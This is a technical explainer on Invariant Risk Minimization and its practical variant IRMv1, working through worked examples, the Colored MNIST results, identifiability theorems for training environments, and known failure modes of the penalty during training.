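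**Violation of the normal equations.** The trouble comes from the matrix inverse. Multiplying it out leaves the normal equations, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], which hold exactly when w is optimal. The new penalty is the squared length of the difference between the two sides. In the example this difference is (0, −cσ²), so the penalty is c²σ⁴, a smooth bowl with its lowest point at c = 0. For σ² = 10, the two penalties compare as follows:

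| c | Squared distance between final layers | Violation of the normal equations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |

**Fixing the final layer.** A network could drive the new penalty towards zero without discarding any nuisance. For example, dividing Φ by 100 and multiplying w by 100 leaves every prediction the same but reduces the penalty by a factor of 10,000. To prevent this, Arjovsky and colleagues fix w in advance and train only Φ. They lose nothing by this, since any change to w can be moved into Φ.

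The fixed w can even be the single number 1, so that Φ outputs the prediction itself. This is surprising, because a one-number representation seems too poor to reveal what a network relies on. The justification is a theorem for linear models with convex, differentiable risks. Let v be the vector of weights that the whole predictor puts on the inputs. Then v can be split into a linear representation and a final layer that is optimal in every environment if and only if

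v · ∇R_e(v) = 0 for every e.

The left-hand side is the rate at which the risk changes when all outputs grow in proportion. One direction of the proof is immediate, because if a final layer is optimal in an environment, no change to it, including rescaling, lowers the risk there. For the other direction, we take the prediction itself as the representation. Since the risk is convex, the condition then makes 1 the best multiplier in every environment.

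In Example 1 the condition settles the answer. For the predictor aX₁ + bX₂ with half the squared error as the loss, it reads

σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

For this to hold at both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, the bracket and b² must each be zero. Then b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. Setting a = 0 gives the constant 0, and setting a = 1 gives X₁, which has the lower risk.

**Other losses.** For square loss with w = 1, the violation of the normal equations is the derivative of the risk with respect to w (up to a constant factor). The derivative also exists for cross-entropy and other differentiable losses, which gives the final method, IRMv1:

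minimise Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ × (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²] over Φ.

For a classifier, the derivative shows whether the outputs are underconfident or overconfident in an environment. If larger outputs would reduce the loss in environment A and smaller ones would reduce it in environment B, the predictor depends on something more reliable in A.

Restricting w to a multiplier helps when environments barely overlap. If X₁ lies between 0 and 1 in one environment and between 2 and 3 in another, we have no shared values at which to compare means, but we can still check whether the same multiplier is optimal in both.

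The restriction also leaves some non-invariant predictors unpenalised. If Y averages 3 in one environment and 5 in another, a predictor that always outputs 0 gets no penalty, because 0 multiplied by any number is still 0. Arjovsky and colleagues expected the ordinary loss to rule out this predictor, but left open whether it would rule out all the others. Kamath and colleagues later found some that it does not rule out, in a version of the two-bit model with a more reliable digit.

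### The training procedure

Networks usually train on mini-batches, which are small random samples of the data. Squaring a derivative estimated from one mini-batch gives a number that is too large on average, because

E[(estimate)²] = (true derivative)² + variance of the estimate.

The fix is to draw two independent mini-batches and multiply their derivatives. The errors are independent, so on average the product equals the true squared derivative, although a single product may be negative. Each training step then goes as follows:

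1. Draw two mini-batches from each environment.
2. Compute the network's outputs, multiply them by a dummy variable w set to 1, and compute the average loss in each mini-batch.
3. Differentiate both averages with respect to w and multiply the two derivatives. This is the environment's penalty.
4. Add up the losses and λ times the penalties over all environments.
5. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the total, leaving w at 1.

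The paper's formula sums over the b examples in a mini-batch without dividing by b, so it overstates the penalty by a factor of b. The sample code uses averages instead. It runs a multi-dimensional version of Example 1, with noise standard deviations of 0.1 and 1 in the two environments. It multiplies the ordinary loss by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unscaled, which is equivalent to a λ of 100,000.

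### The penalty in the two-bit model

In the two-bit model, the digit X₁ disagrees with the label Y 25% of the time, and the colour X₂ 10% and 20% of the time in the two training environments. For a predictor f and the loss ½(f − Y)², the derivative at w = 1 is

E[f²] − E[fY].

The best predictor that uses only the digit is f = 0.5 × X₁. Its mean square, E[f²], is 0.25. The mean of X₁Y is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so E[fY] is also 0.25, and the derivative is zero in both environments.

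Now take c × X₂, which uses only colour. The mean of X₂Y is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the first environment and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the second, so the derivatives are

c² − 0.8c and c² − 0.6c.

Both are zero at c = 0. Otherwise, the first is zero only at c = 0.8 and the second only at c = 0.6. The compromise c = 0.7 gives −0.07 and +0.07, so each environment adds 0.07² = 0.0049 to the penalty. Larger outputs would lower the loss in the environment where colour is more reliable, and smaller outputs would lower it in the other.

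Mixtures of the two bits fail as well. For aX₁ + bX₂, the derivative is

a² + b² − 0.5a + (1 − 2β)b(a − 1),

where β is the rate at which colour disagrees with the label. If it is zero for two different values of β, then b(a − 1) must be zero, so either b = 0 or a = 1. Setting a = 1 leaves b² + 0.5, which is never zero. So b = 0, and a is 0 or 0.5. IRMv1 with a large enough λ therefore comes as close as we like to the digit-only predictor, which has the lower loss of the two.

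The digit-only predictor has a lower IRMv1 objective than the pooled ERM solution only if λ exceeds about 87. The ERM solution's losses add up to 0.436, compared with 0.75 for the digit-only predictor, so the penalty has to make up a difference of 0.314. But the ERM solution's derivatives are −0.042 and +0.042, so its two penalties add up to just 0.0036. At any finite λ, the best predictor still uses colour slightly, because adding a little colour to the digit-only predictor lowers the loss in proportion to the amount added but raises the penalty only in proportion to its square.

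In the same example, the second mini-batch matters because squaring an estimate from a single mini-batch of 25 images would give the digit-only predictor an average penalty of 0.0075 per environment, though its true penalty is zero. This is larger than the true penalty of the predictor 0.7 × X₂. The constant predictor 0 would still receive no penalty, so the error favours outputs near zero.

The two solutions that satisfy the condition, a = 0 and a = 0.5, are separate points, so where training starts can affect where it ends. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) maps the IRMv1 objective for the two-bit model and finds that it often increases along the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one.

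### Simulations with scrambled inputs

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on larger versions of Example 1, with ten causes and ten effects of the target. They used three environments with 1,000 samples each. Some versions added hidden variables that affected the causes, the target and the effects, and some varied the noise in the effects instead of the noise in the target.

In half of the versions, the methods received only scrambled inputs, each a mixture of causes and effects, as a simple stand-in for pixels. Selecting variables can't work here because no subset of the scrambled inputs contains the causes alone, but a representation can undo the mixing. Arjovsky and colleagues report that IRM recovered the weights on causes and effects most accurately in all eight versions, usually with errors orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP rejected most variables, so it rarely gave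 weight to effects but missed many causes.

### The coloured digits

The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST, the image task behind the two-bit model. Networks have to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 despite 25% label noise, and colour matches the noisy label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% at test. Each training environment has 25,000 images of 14 by 14 pixels, with one channel for each colour. Arjovsky and colleagues report these accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations over ten runs:

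| Predictor | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

IRM's training accuracy was 16.6 points lower than that of empirical risk minimisation, but its test accuracy was almost 50 points higher. Arjovsky and colleagues write that the greyscale network beats IRM "only slightly", but the gap in test accuracy is six points.

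Some of that gap comes from colour. The IRM network's accuracy fell by 3.9 points between training and test, compared with 0.5 for the greyscale network. A rough estimate of how often the IRM network used colour can be made by assuming that it classified some images purely by colour and the rest purely by digit. Colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in training and 10% at test, so a fall of 3.9 points would mean that the network used colour for about 5% of images. Its accuracy on the rest would be about 70%, a little below the greyscale network's, so the penalty may also have made it worse at recognising digits.

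Arjovsky and colleagues also compared, across environments, how often the label was 1 among images with the same network output. For an invariant predictor, this frequency would be the same in every environment. It varied much less between environments for IRM than for ERM, but still differed at extreme outputs. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that too few images had such outputs for the penalty to correct these differences.

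### How the settings were chosen

The IRM result depends on settings that the experimenters chose using the test environment. *Fishr* (2021), which reuses these settings, reports that they came from a random search over 50 trials. The selected network had 390 hidden units per layer and trained for 501 passes over the data. The penalty weight rose to about 91,257 after the first 190 passes, which gave the network time to learn useful features before the penalty dominated the loss.

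Kamath and colleagues report that the IRM network was selected for having the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, while the settings for ERM were arbitrary. This favours IRM, and 66.9% is therefore an optimistic estimate of the accuracy someone would get without test labels. The selection can't explain the whole difference, because IRMv1 still had clearly lower test loss than ERM when Kamath and colleagues ran both methods 100 times with random settings and square loss. But the run with the best training objective did notably worse at test than always predicting 0.

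Choosing by accuracy on held-out training images would select ERM if it were among the candidates, because its colour-based network scores 87.4% and the IRM network scores 70.8%. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) chose the penalty weight this way, but only from four values between 10,000 and 100,000, so every candidate was far from ERM. It also kept the switch at step 190 from the original experiment.

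Later work has mostly kept the original practice. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes selection on test-environment data as standard for this task and adds that earlier researchers also used test performance to set the ranges of candidate values. The chosen penalty weight λ doesn't carry over between versions of the task. For a variant with three training environments and a smaller network, *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) used a grid search and chose a λ of 20.

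### What the coloured digits leave open

Colored MNIST is an unusually favourable case. The nuisance is a single bit that fills a whole colour channel, it varies between the two training environments by design, and the signal behaves identically in both. The network is small and has plenty of training images. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) found that IRM methods that work in typical settings get significantly worse when the network is slightly larger or the training set is smaller, and it attributes this to overfitting. A network that fits every training example almost perfectly has almost no loss left to reduce in any environment, so the penalty vanishes whatever features the network uses.

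IRM's success with a colour channel is also weak evidence that it can handle nuisances that are harder to separate from the rest of the input, such as the style of a sentence. Tan and colleagues cite a 2021 case study by Dranker and colleagues on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In that study, IRM improved little on ERM on naturally occurring data. On their web page for the IRM paper, last changed in 2022, Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that making the idea work at scale "remains a thorny problem" but think it is too early to give up.

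Researchers continue to use the task because they know exactly what a good predictor should do. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) keeps the digits and the 25% label noise but replaces colour with a bright marker whose relation to the label reverses at test time. The paper tries thirteen invariant-learning methods at a range of penalty strengths. Some performed nearly as well as a predictor that uses only the digit, but the penalty strength at which they did so varied by method.

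## Checking whether the environments determine the invariant predictor

In the coloured-digit task, two training environments are enough to rule out colour. With other data, a predictor can be invariant across the training environments and still rely on nuisance, because some combination of nuisance variables happens to look the same in all of them. Neither more data from the same environments nor a better optimiser would reveal this, so theorems on the problem usually assume unlimited data from each environment and an optimiser that always finds the best solution.

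### The linear theorem

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models in which

Y = Z₁γ + ε and X = (Z₁, Z₂)S.

Z₁ is the signal, Z₂ is the nuisance, and γ is a fixed vector of weights. The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁, but it may be correlated with Z₂, so the nuisance can help prediction. The fixed matrix S mixes signal and nuisance into the observed inputs, and some linear map must recover Z₁ from those inputs.

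Let d be the number of inputs and r the rank of Φ, meaning the number of independent directions that Φ keeps. The training environments are in "linear general position" of degree r if there are more than d − r + d/r of them and if, for every non-zero vector x,

dim span{E_e[XᵀX]x − E_e[Xᵀε], over training environments e} > d − r.

A representation of rank r that gives an invariant predictor in such training environments also gives one in all environments.

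The second condition concerns the gradients of the squared error. If a linear predictor's weights differ from the causal weights by x, the vector inside the brackets is the gradient of its squared error in environment e, up to a constant factor. If the final layer is optimal in every environment, Φ must map all these gradients to zero, so they must lie in its null space, which has d − r dimensions. General position rules this out unless x is zero, which leaves only the causal weights. Arjovsky and colleagues also show that, once there are enough environments, the condition on the gradients fails only for a negligible set of them.

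For a linear model with 392 inputs, the size of a coloured digit image, the theorem requires more than 783 environments if the representation has rank 1 and more than 198 if it has rank 196. For Example 1, which has two inputs and a representation of rank 1, it requires more than three, although two are enough to determine the answer. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic. It also doesn't cover the two-bit model because, as Kamath and colleagues point out, flipping a sign is not the same as adding independent noise.

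*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* raises the more serious objection that the theorem does not establish what rank IRM's solution will have. The theorem also does not cover cases with too few environments.

### Counting nuisance dimensions

The same paper answers both points in a model of its own. The label Y is +1 with a fixed probability η and −1 otherwise. It produces a signal z_c and a nuisance z_e:

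z_c ~ Gaussian(Y·μ_c, σ_c²I) and z_e ~ Gaussian(Y·μ_e, σ_e²I).

The observed input is f(z_c, z_e), where f loses no information. Only the nuisance mean μ_e and variance σ_e² differ between environments. The best predictor that uses only the signal has log-odds of

(2/σ_c²) μ_c·z_c + log(η/(1 − η)).

Let E be the number of training environments and d_e the number of nuisance dimensions. For linear f and linear Φ, the paper proves two results:

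- If E ≤ d_e and the nuisance means are linearly independent, some representation that uses the nuisance satisfies IRM's constraint and has lower risk than the signal-only predictor. IRM minimises risk subject to that constraint, so its solution relies on nuisance.
- If E > d_e and the environments meet certain conditions on their means and variances, every non-trivial solution that satisfies the constraint uses only the signal. The one with the lowest risk is the signal-only predictor above.

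### A nuisance that looks invariant

Two nuisance variables, z₁ and z₂, are enough to show the failure. Suppose the signal has mean +1 in the +1 class and −1 in the other. In the +1 class, (z₁, z₂) has mean (2, 1) in environment A and (1, 2) in environment B, and the signs are reversed in the other class. Every variable has variance 1 within each class, and the classes are equally common.

Neither nuisance variable looks stable alone. The best log-odds from z₁ are 4z₁ in A and 2z₁ in B, and for z₂ the coefficients are the other way round. But consider their scaled sum,

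s = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

In the +1 class, s has mean 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 and variance 1 in both environments. The best log-odds from s are therefore 4.24s in both, so s satisfies IRM's constraint. If the nuisance means become (−1, −1) in a new environment, the mean of s falls to −1.41.

| Predictor | Accuracy in A and B | Accuracy with nuisance means (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 84% | 84% |
| s only | 98% | 8% |
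| Signal and s | 99% | 20% |

IRM selects the predictor in the last row, which has log-odds of 2z_c + 3z₁ + 3z₂. Ordinary logistic regression on the pooled data gives the same predictor. Since A and B mirror each other, this predictor puts equal weight on z₁ and z₂, so it uses the nuisance only through s, which the constraint allows.

A different invariance condition would not help, because s has the same joint distribution with the label in A and B and therefore satisfies marginal, class-conditional and predictive invariance. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* extends its results to several later objectives, including one that penalises differences in risk between environments. Those differences are zero here for a predictor that uses only s.

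ICP would exclude the nuisance because it tests sets of measured variables, and any set that contains z₁, z₂ or both has coefficients that differ between A and B. IRM can combine variables before it checks for stability, and s is one of the combinations it can form.

The general construction looks for a direction p in the nuisance space with

p·μ_e = σ_e²μ̃ in every training environment,

where μ̃ is a constant. This is one equation per environment in d_e unknowns, so a solution exists whenever E ≤ d_e and the means are linearly independent. With balanced classes, the nuisance along p beats the signal in every environment where σ_eμ̃ exceeds ‖μ_c‖/σ_c. In the example, 2.12 exceeds 1. In the paper's simulated cases, this kept happening until the number of environments was roughly d_e − d_c, where d_c is the number of signal dimensions.

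### What a third environment adds

Suppose we add an environment C with nuisance means (1, 1). The mean of s there is 1.41, so the best log-odds from s are 2.83s instead of 4.24s, and the constraint excludes s.

It also excludes every other linear use of the nuisance. A linear representation has the form Az_c + Bz_e. With equal variances, the condition for an optimal final layer differs between environments only in the term Bμ_e, so Bμ_e must be the same in all three. B therefore sends both μ_A − μ_B = (1, −1) and μ_A − μ_C = (1, 0) to zero. These two vectors span the nuisance space, so B is zero.

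A third environment with nuisance means (3, 0) would not have helped. Its means also add up to 3, so s would look as stable as before. The points (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 0) lie on one line, an arrangement that the theorem's condition on the means rules out.

The condition on the variances has a problem that the paper doesn't mention. It requires a certain ratio of means and variances to differ between at least two environments, but with exactly d_e + 1 environments the ratio is always the same across environments. Equal variances cause no problem, as the argument about B shows, but d_e + 1 environments can be too few when the variances are unequal.

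For example, suppose the signal is the same as before and a single nuisance variable has mean 2 and variance 1 in environment A, and mean 3 and variance 3 in environment B. In the +1 class, the score 3z_c + z_e has mean 5 and variance 10 in A, and mean 6 and variance 12 in B. The best log-odds from a Gaussian score are the score multiplied by 2 × mean / variance, and this factor is exactly 1 in both environments. The score therefore passes IRM's constraint, even though there are two environments and only one nuisance dimension. It is right 94% of the time in A and 96% in B, compared with 84% for the signal alone. A similar predictor still exists after small changes to these numbers. A third environment excludes the score unless its nuisance variance also equals twice its nuisance mean minus 3.

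The paper's own simulation used three signal dimensions and six nuisance dimensions. A predictor could reach 71.9% accuracy using the signal alone, and almost perfect accuracy using the nuisance as long as its relation to the label held. With up to six environments, IRM did about as well as ERM, and both failed badly when that relation reversed, although IRM occasionally found the invariant solution with exactly six. With more than six, IRM's accuracy under the reversal rose sharply towards that of the signal-only predictor. The theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues would require more than nine environments for a representation of rank 3 in this setting.

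These counts are discouraging for photographs or text, which may have hundreds of nuisance dimensions. But a nuisance dimension unrelated to the label in every training environment doesn't increase the number of environments needed, at least when variances are equal, because IRM's best solution gives it no weight. The number needed depends on how many independent directions of the nuisance help to separate the classes during training.

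### Nonlinear representations

With nonlinear representations, counting dimensions no longer gives a guarantee. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to show that each environment removes one degree of freedom there too, but could not find a suitable condition that holds for almost all environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* argues that the intuition is wrong, and constructs a predictor that ignores nuisance near the training data and uses it everywhere else:

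1. In the nuisance space, draw balls around the class means of each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of its examples.
2. Inside the balls, let Φ output only the signal.
3. Outside the balls, let Φ output both the signal and the nuisance.
4. For the final layer, use the weights that ERM would choose for the signal and the nuisance together.

With 100 nuisance dimensions of variance 1 and balls of radius 14.1, the paper's bound implies that at most about four in a million training examples fall outside the balls. The predictor is identical to the signal-only one on all the others. The gradient penalty shrinks with the square of that fraction, so it is also close to zero. Telling the two predictors apart would require a very large sample.

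Suppose the class means in a new environment are at least 15 units from every training mean, which is a shift of 1.5 standard deviations per dimension if spread evenly over 100 dimensions. A typical new example then lies at a squared distance of about 15² + 100 = 325 from the nearest training mean, while the balls extend only to a squared distance of 200. Nearly every new example therefore falls outside the balls, where the predictor is the same as ERM's. The paper's general bound is looser: with ten training environments, it guarantees this for 99.9% of examples when the new means are about 44 units from the training means. If the nuisance also points strongly enough towards the wrong class, and ERM's weights suited every training environment reasonably well, the predictor is wrong on roughly 97.5% of examples or more.

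The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores almost as well as possible on the training objective, but not that gradient descent would find it. A network would have to learn where the balls end from data that almost never cross their edges. Still, the objective does not constrain what the network does outside the balls.

The construction works because the new environment hardly overlaps with the old ones. Kamath and colleagues describe it as letting the representation memorise the training environments. In the two-bit model, every environment contains all four combinations of digit and colour, so no input lies outside the training data and nothing similar is possible.

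*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* also argues that if the training environments did cover the space of possible environments, ERM would do just as well. The two-bit model shows why this is too strong as a general claim about IRM. Its training environments cover all the inputs, but not all the rates at which colour and label can disagree. ERM fails when that rate rises to 90%, while the digit-only predictor is unaffected. Overlap in the inputs can be enough to give IRM an advantage, and is much easier to obtain than a sample of every possible shift.

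### Overlap and the information in the signal

According to Kamath and colleagues, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* argues that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only when the environments overlap significantly. But overlap can also make ERM sufficient, depending on how much the signal reveals about the label. In 2021, Ahuja and co-authors distinguished a fully informative signal, where the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once we know the signal, from a partly informative one, where the rest of the input does add something.

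In the two-bit model, the digit is only partly informative because colour copies the label itself, including its noise. If colour copied the digit instead, the digit would be fully informative. In every environment, the mean label would be 0.5 for a +1 digit and −0.5 for a −1 digit, whatever the colour. ERM alone would learn 0.5 × X₁, provided that all four inputs occurred. IRM's constraint would add nothing, since a representation keeping both bits would satisfy it.

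Suppose that in this second version colour always matches the digit in training. Only two of the four inputs then occur, and 0.5 × X₁ and 0.5 × X₂ make the same predictions on both. Adding more such environments would not distinguish the two predictors, and neither ERM nor IRM favours the one that uses the digit. If even a small fraction of the images had mismatched colours, enough data would distinguish them.

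Animal photographs can fall into either case. If an animal's outline is always clear enough to identify the species, and label errors are clerical, the outline is fully informative and the scenery adds nothing. In haze, the scenery helps identify the species when the outline is unclear, so the outline is only partly informative.

Missing overlap in the signal is a separate problem. If a new environment contains signal values that never occurred in training, agreement between the training environments doesn't determine the right output for those values. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss one way around this, which is again to assume a simple final layer, such as a linear one. The assumption may be reasonable for a physical law, but the training data can't confirm it outside the range they cover.

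### When two environments can stand for all of them

Kamath and colleagues give a more hopeful result for inputs and labels that take finitely many values. They describe each environment by a parameter θ, such as the rate at which colour disagrees with the label. If the probability of every combination of input and label is an analytic function of θ, meaning that its values on a short interval determine it everywhere, then almost any two distinct training environments determine which predictors are invariant.

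The proof relies on a finite set of inputs allowing only finitely many representations that differ in which inputs they merge. For each representation, the difference in mean label between two environments is analytic in the parameters, so it is either zero for all pairs of environments or non-zero for almost all of them. In the two-bit model, the mean label at colour +1 is 1 − 2β, so any two environments with different values of β are enough to show that colour is not invariant.

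This result is about IRM's original constraint. For the version that tests only a scalar multiplier, as IRMv1 does, Kamath and colleagues' general proof needs a continuous range of training environments.

Even if the probabilities vary continuously with θ, the training environments may not determine the invariant predictor. Suppose θ is the age of a printer, and colour disagrees with the label 10% of the time during the first quarter of the printer's life but more and more often after that. Colour would look stable in any number of training environments from the first quarter. Kamath and colleagues prove that this can happen in a continuous family even with infinitely many training environments. An analyst who relies on two environments therefore assumes that whatever varies between them keeps varying in the same regular way beyond them.

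There may also be several invariant predictors to choose from. Kamath and colleagues construct an example with two features, each equal to −1, 0 or 1. In every environment, the mean label is 0.3X₁ given the first feature and 0.3X₂ given the second, but no invariant predictor can use both. X₁ takes each value a third of the time. X₂ is zero with probability 1/3 + 2θ, where θ lies between −1/6 and 1/3. The losses are

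0.47 for the predictor 0.3X₁ and 0.47 + 0.09θ for the predictor 0.3X₂.

If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects X₂. As θ approaches 1/3, X₂ is almost always zero, and a predictor based on it does no better than a constant. X₁ has the better worst case, but we can know this only if we know the range of θ.

### Methods that need fewer environments

In the Gaussian model, IRM does not use information that could identify the signal from fewer environments. Invariant-feature subspace recovery, a method from 2022, compares the distribution of inputs within one class across environments. A version that compares means needs d_e + 1 environments, and one that compares covariances can work with two.

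The case with two nuisance variables shows how, once their variance in environment B is raised from 1 to 2. IRM still fails, this time because of z₂ alone. In the +1 class, z₂ has mean 1 and variance 1 in A, and mean 2 and variance 2 in B, so the best log-odds from z₂ are 2z₂ in both. However, the variances of (z_c, z₁, z₂) within that class are (1, 1, 1) in A and (1, 2, 2) in B, so only the signal has the same variance in both environments. Comparing variances still identifies the signal if a fixed linear map scrambles the variables, because the signal is then the only linear combination of inputs whose variance doesn't change.

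This requires the nuisance variance to change in every direction. With the original variances, all equal to 1, comparing covariances would give no information. Iterative feature matching repeats this kind of comparison with new environments, removing some of the remaining nuisance dimensions in each round. In a variant of the model where the nuisance covariances vary randomly enough, the number of environments it needs grows only logarithmically with d_e. If each round halved the remaining dimensions, removing 1,000 would take about ten rounds.

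Both methods require the signal to satisfy class-conditional invariance, so they share that condition's weakness when the label derives from the signal and the mix of inputs changes.

### Identifying a causal graph from two auxiliary environments

Recent work on measured variables tries to recover the whole causal graph, which includes the direct causes of the target. Montagna (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*, proves that a base environment and two auxiliary ones are enough to identify the graph, for any number of variables and any form of nonlinear relation between them. The structural equations must be the same in every environment, and only the noise may change.

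The proof uses the curvature of the log-density of the data at the point where every noise term equals its mean. Each auxiliary environment changes that curvature, and when the noise is Gaussian, each noise term contributes a separate number to the change. The two auxiliary environments therefore give two numbers per noise term. If the ratio of the two numbers differs from term to term, it distinguishes the terms and the variables each one enters.

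For example, suppose the first auxiliary environment doubles the standard deviations of two noise terms. If the second doubles one and triples the other, the ratios are 1 and about 1.19, and the method can separate the terms. If the second scales both by the same factor, the ratios are equal and the proof doesn't apply.

*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* drops the requirements that the noise be Gaussian and that environments only rescale it, and compares the slopes of the log-density instead of its curvature. In a model where X₁ causes X₂, one computes the change in slope in the direction of X₂ between the base environment and each of two auxiliary environments. The ratio of these two changes depends only on the noise in X₂, so it is independent of X₁. The corresponding ratio for X₁ depends on both noise terms and is not independent of X₂. Testing whether each ratio is independent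 of the other variable therefore reveals which variable is the cause.

The assumptions remain strong:

| Assumption | Montagna | *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian | Any strictly positive density |
| Change between environments | Rescales the noise | Changes the noise distribution |
| Which noise terms must change | All | All |
| Hidden common causes | None | None |
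| Structural equations | Acyclic and invertible | Acyclic and invertible |

Both results also exclude some coincidences, such as effects that cancel exactly.

The graph results require every noise term to change across environments, including the noise in the target, which ICP assumes to be stable. An analyst therefore can't expect the graph results to hold in environments that suit ICP. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* shows that one can detect from the data when some noise terms didn't change, but leaves open what is still identifiable in that case.

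Both results apply only to variables that have already been measured, so neither solves the problem IRM addresses. Both papers support their theory with synthetic data. Estimating slopes or curvatures of a density from a finite sample also gets harder as the number of variables grows.

### A checklist

Most of these checks need only labelled data from each environment and an ordinary trained network.

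1. **Count the directions that vary.** For each environment, compute the difference between the class means of the features that an ordinary network learns. Then count the independent directions in which these differences vary from one environment to another, ignoring variation that sampling error could explain. With two environments there is at most one such direction, however many images they contain.
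2. **Compare that count with the list of nuisances.** If lighting, scenery and camera angle could each shift separately and the environments vary in only one direction, some mixture of the three may look invariant.
3. **Test for overlap.** Train a classifier to guess the environment from the input. If it is almost always right, the environments barely overlap, and agreement between them says little about inputs elsewhere. Unlabelled inputs from the intended place of use allow the same test against the training data.
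4. **Look for missing combinations.** Check whether each nuisance value occurs with each signal value. If every cow stands on grass, collect or edit some images before choosing a training method.
5. **Ask where the label's noise comes from.** If the nuisance can't reveal anything about the label beyond what the signal reveals, ERM with good overlap may be enough.
6. **Leave out one environment at a time.** If the selected features change when one environment is missing, the remaining ones did not determine the answer. If nothing changes, the environments may still share a blind spot, as (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 0) do.
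7. **Write down the assumption that replaces the missing environments.** It might be a linear final layer, a nuisance variance that changes in every direction, or the absence of hidden causes. Each makes a small number of environments sufficient in some theorem, and someone who knows how the data arose should be able to say whether it is plausible.

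## Training with an invariance penalty, and what goes wrong

Even when the environments determine the invariant predictor, training may not find it. IRMv1 replaces IRM's constraint with a test of a single multiplier, softens that test into a penalty, and estimates the penalty from a finite sample. The first simplification can favour the wrong predictor even with unlimited data, and the other two can cause problems during training.

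### A predictor that satisfies the gradient condition and uses colour

Kamath and colleagues exposed the weakness by making the digit in the two-bit model more reliable. It now disagrees with the label 10% of the time instead of 25%, while the colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The best predictor that uses only the digit is 0.8 × X₁, and exact IRM selects it. The scalar relaxation, which IRMv1 approaches as λ grows, selects

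f = 0.625X₁ + 0.331X₂.

When the digit bit is +1, this predictor outputs 0.956 if the colour bit is +1 and 0.294 if it is −1, so it depends on colour.

To check the gradient condition, we need E[f²] = E[fY] in each environment. The mean of X₁Y is 0.8. Let b = 1 − 2β be the mean of X₂Y, which is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. The errors in the two bits are independent, so the mean of X₁X₂ is 0.8b. Then

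E[f²] = 0.625² + 0.331² + 2 × 0.625 × 0.331 × 0.8b = 0.5 + 0.331b,
E[fY] = 0.625 × 0.8 + 0.331b = 0.5 + 0.331b.

The two sides agree for every b. The penalty is therefore zero in both training environments and in any other environment of this kind, so collecting more environments would not reveal the problem.

Exact IRM rejects f because it compares mean labels at each output value. When both bits are +1, the mean label is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second, so an output of 0.956 is too high in both. When the digit is +1 and the colour is −1, the means are 0.385 and 0.5, so an output of 0.294 is too low in both. A single multiplier can't correct outputs that are too high for some images and too low for others, and here the two errors cancel exactly.

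The losses, again half the squared error, are as follows:

| Predictor | β = 0.2 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit only (exact IRM) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Pooled ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Scalar relaxation | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

(Kamath and colleagues give 0.28 for ERM at test. The predictor they list has that loss at β = 0.8, and 0.30 at β = 0.9. The ranking is the same either way.)

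The relaxation therefore does worse than using no penalty. Strengthening the penalty makes the predictor worse by raising the weight on colour from 0.246 at λ = 0 to 0.331 in the limit. The relaxation still selects this predictor as long as the average β in training stays below about 0.29.

Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, worked out when such solutions exist. With square loss, they exist only when the digit's error rate is below about 14.6% or above 85.4%, so the problem did not appear in the original model, where the rate is 25%. With cross-entropy, Kamath and colleagues find the same failure for error rates below about 7.7%.

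The outputs of all three predictors in the table have the same sign as the digit, so each predictor is right 90% of the time in every environment, and measuring only accuracy would show no difference between them. The harm is in the confidence of the outputs, which matters if anyone uses them as probabilities.

When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on an image version of this example, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, so the damage was milder than the algebra predicts. It was more visible when the network processed digit and colour in separate branches, as the two-bit model does.

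### Failures during training

The most common failure in *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an unofficial attempt to reproduce the coloured-digit result, was a network that gives the same output for every image. Its accuracy stays at 50% in every environment and never recovers. With cross-entropy, the loss also settles at 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. This happens when the penalty is too large compared with the ordinary loss, because shrinking all the outputs reduces the penalty whatever features they depend on. In the original two-bit model, 0.7 × X₂ has a total penalty of 0.0098, and 0.01 × X₂ has about a hundredth of that, though both use only colour.

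Huh and Baidya report this on the coloured digits in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022). Their IRMv1 networks had a loss of 0.69 in both training and test environments, but accuracy averaged 73% in training and 23% at test. The outputs had shrunk almost to zero, but their signs still mostly followed colour. If the penalty is too small, the result is ERM, with training accuracy above 80% and test accuracy near 10%.

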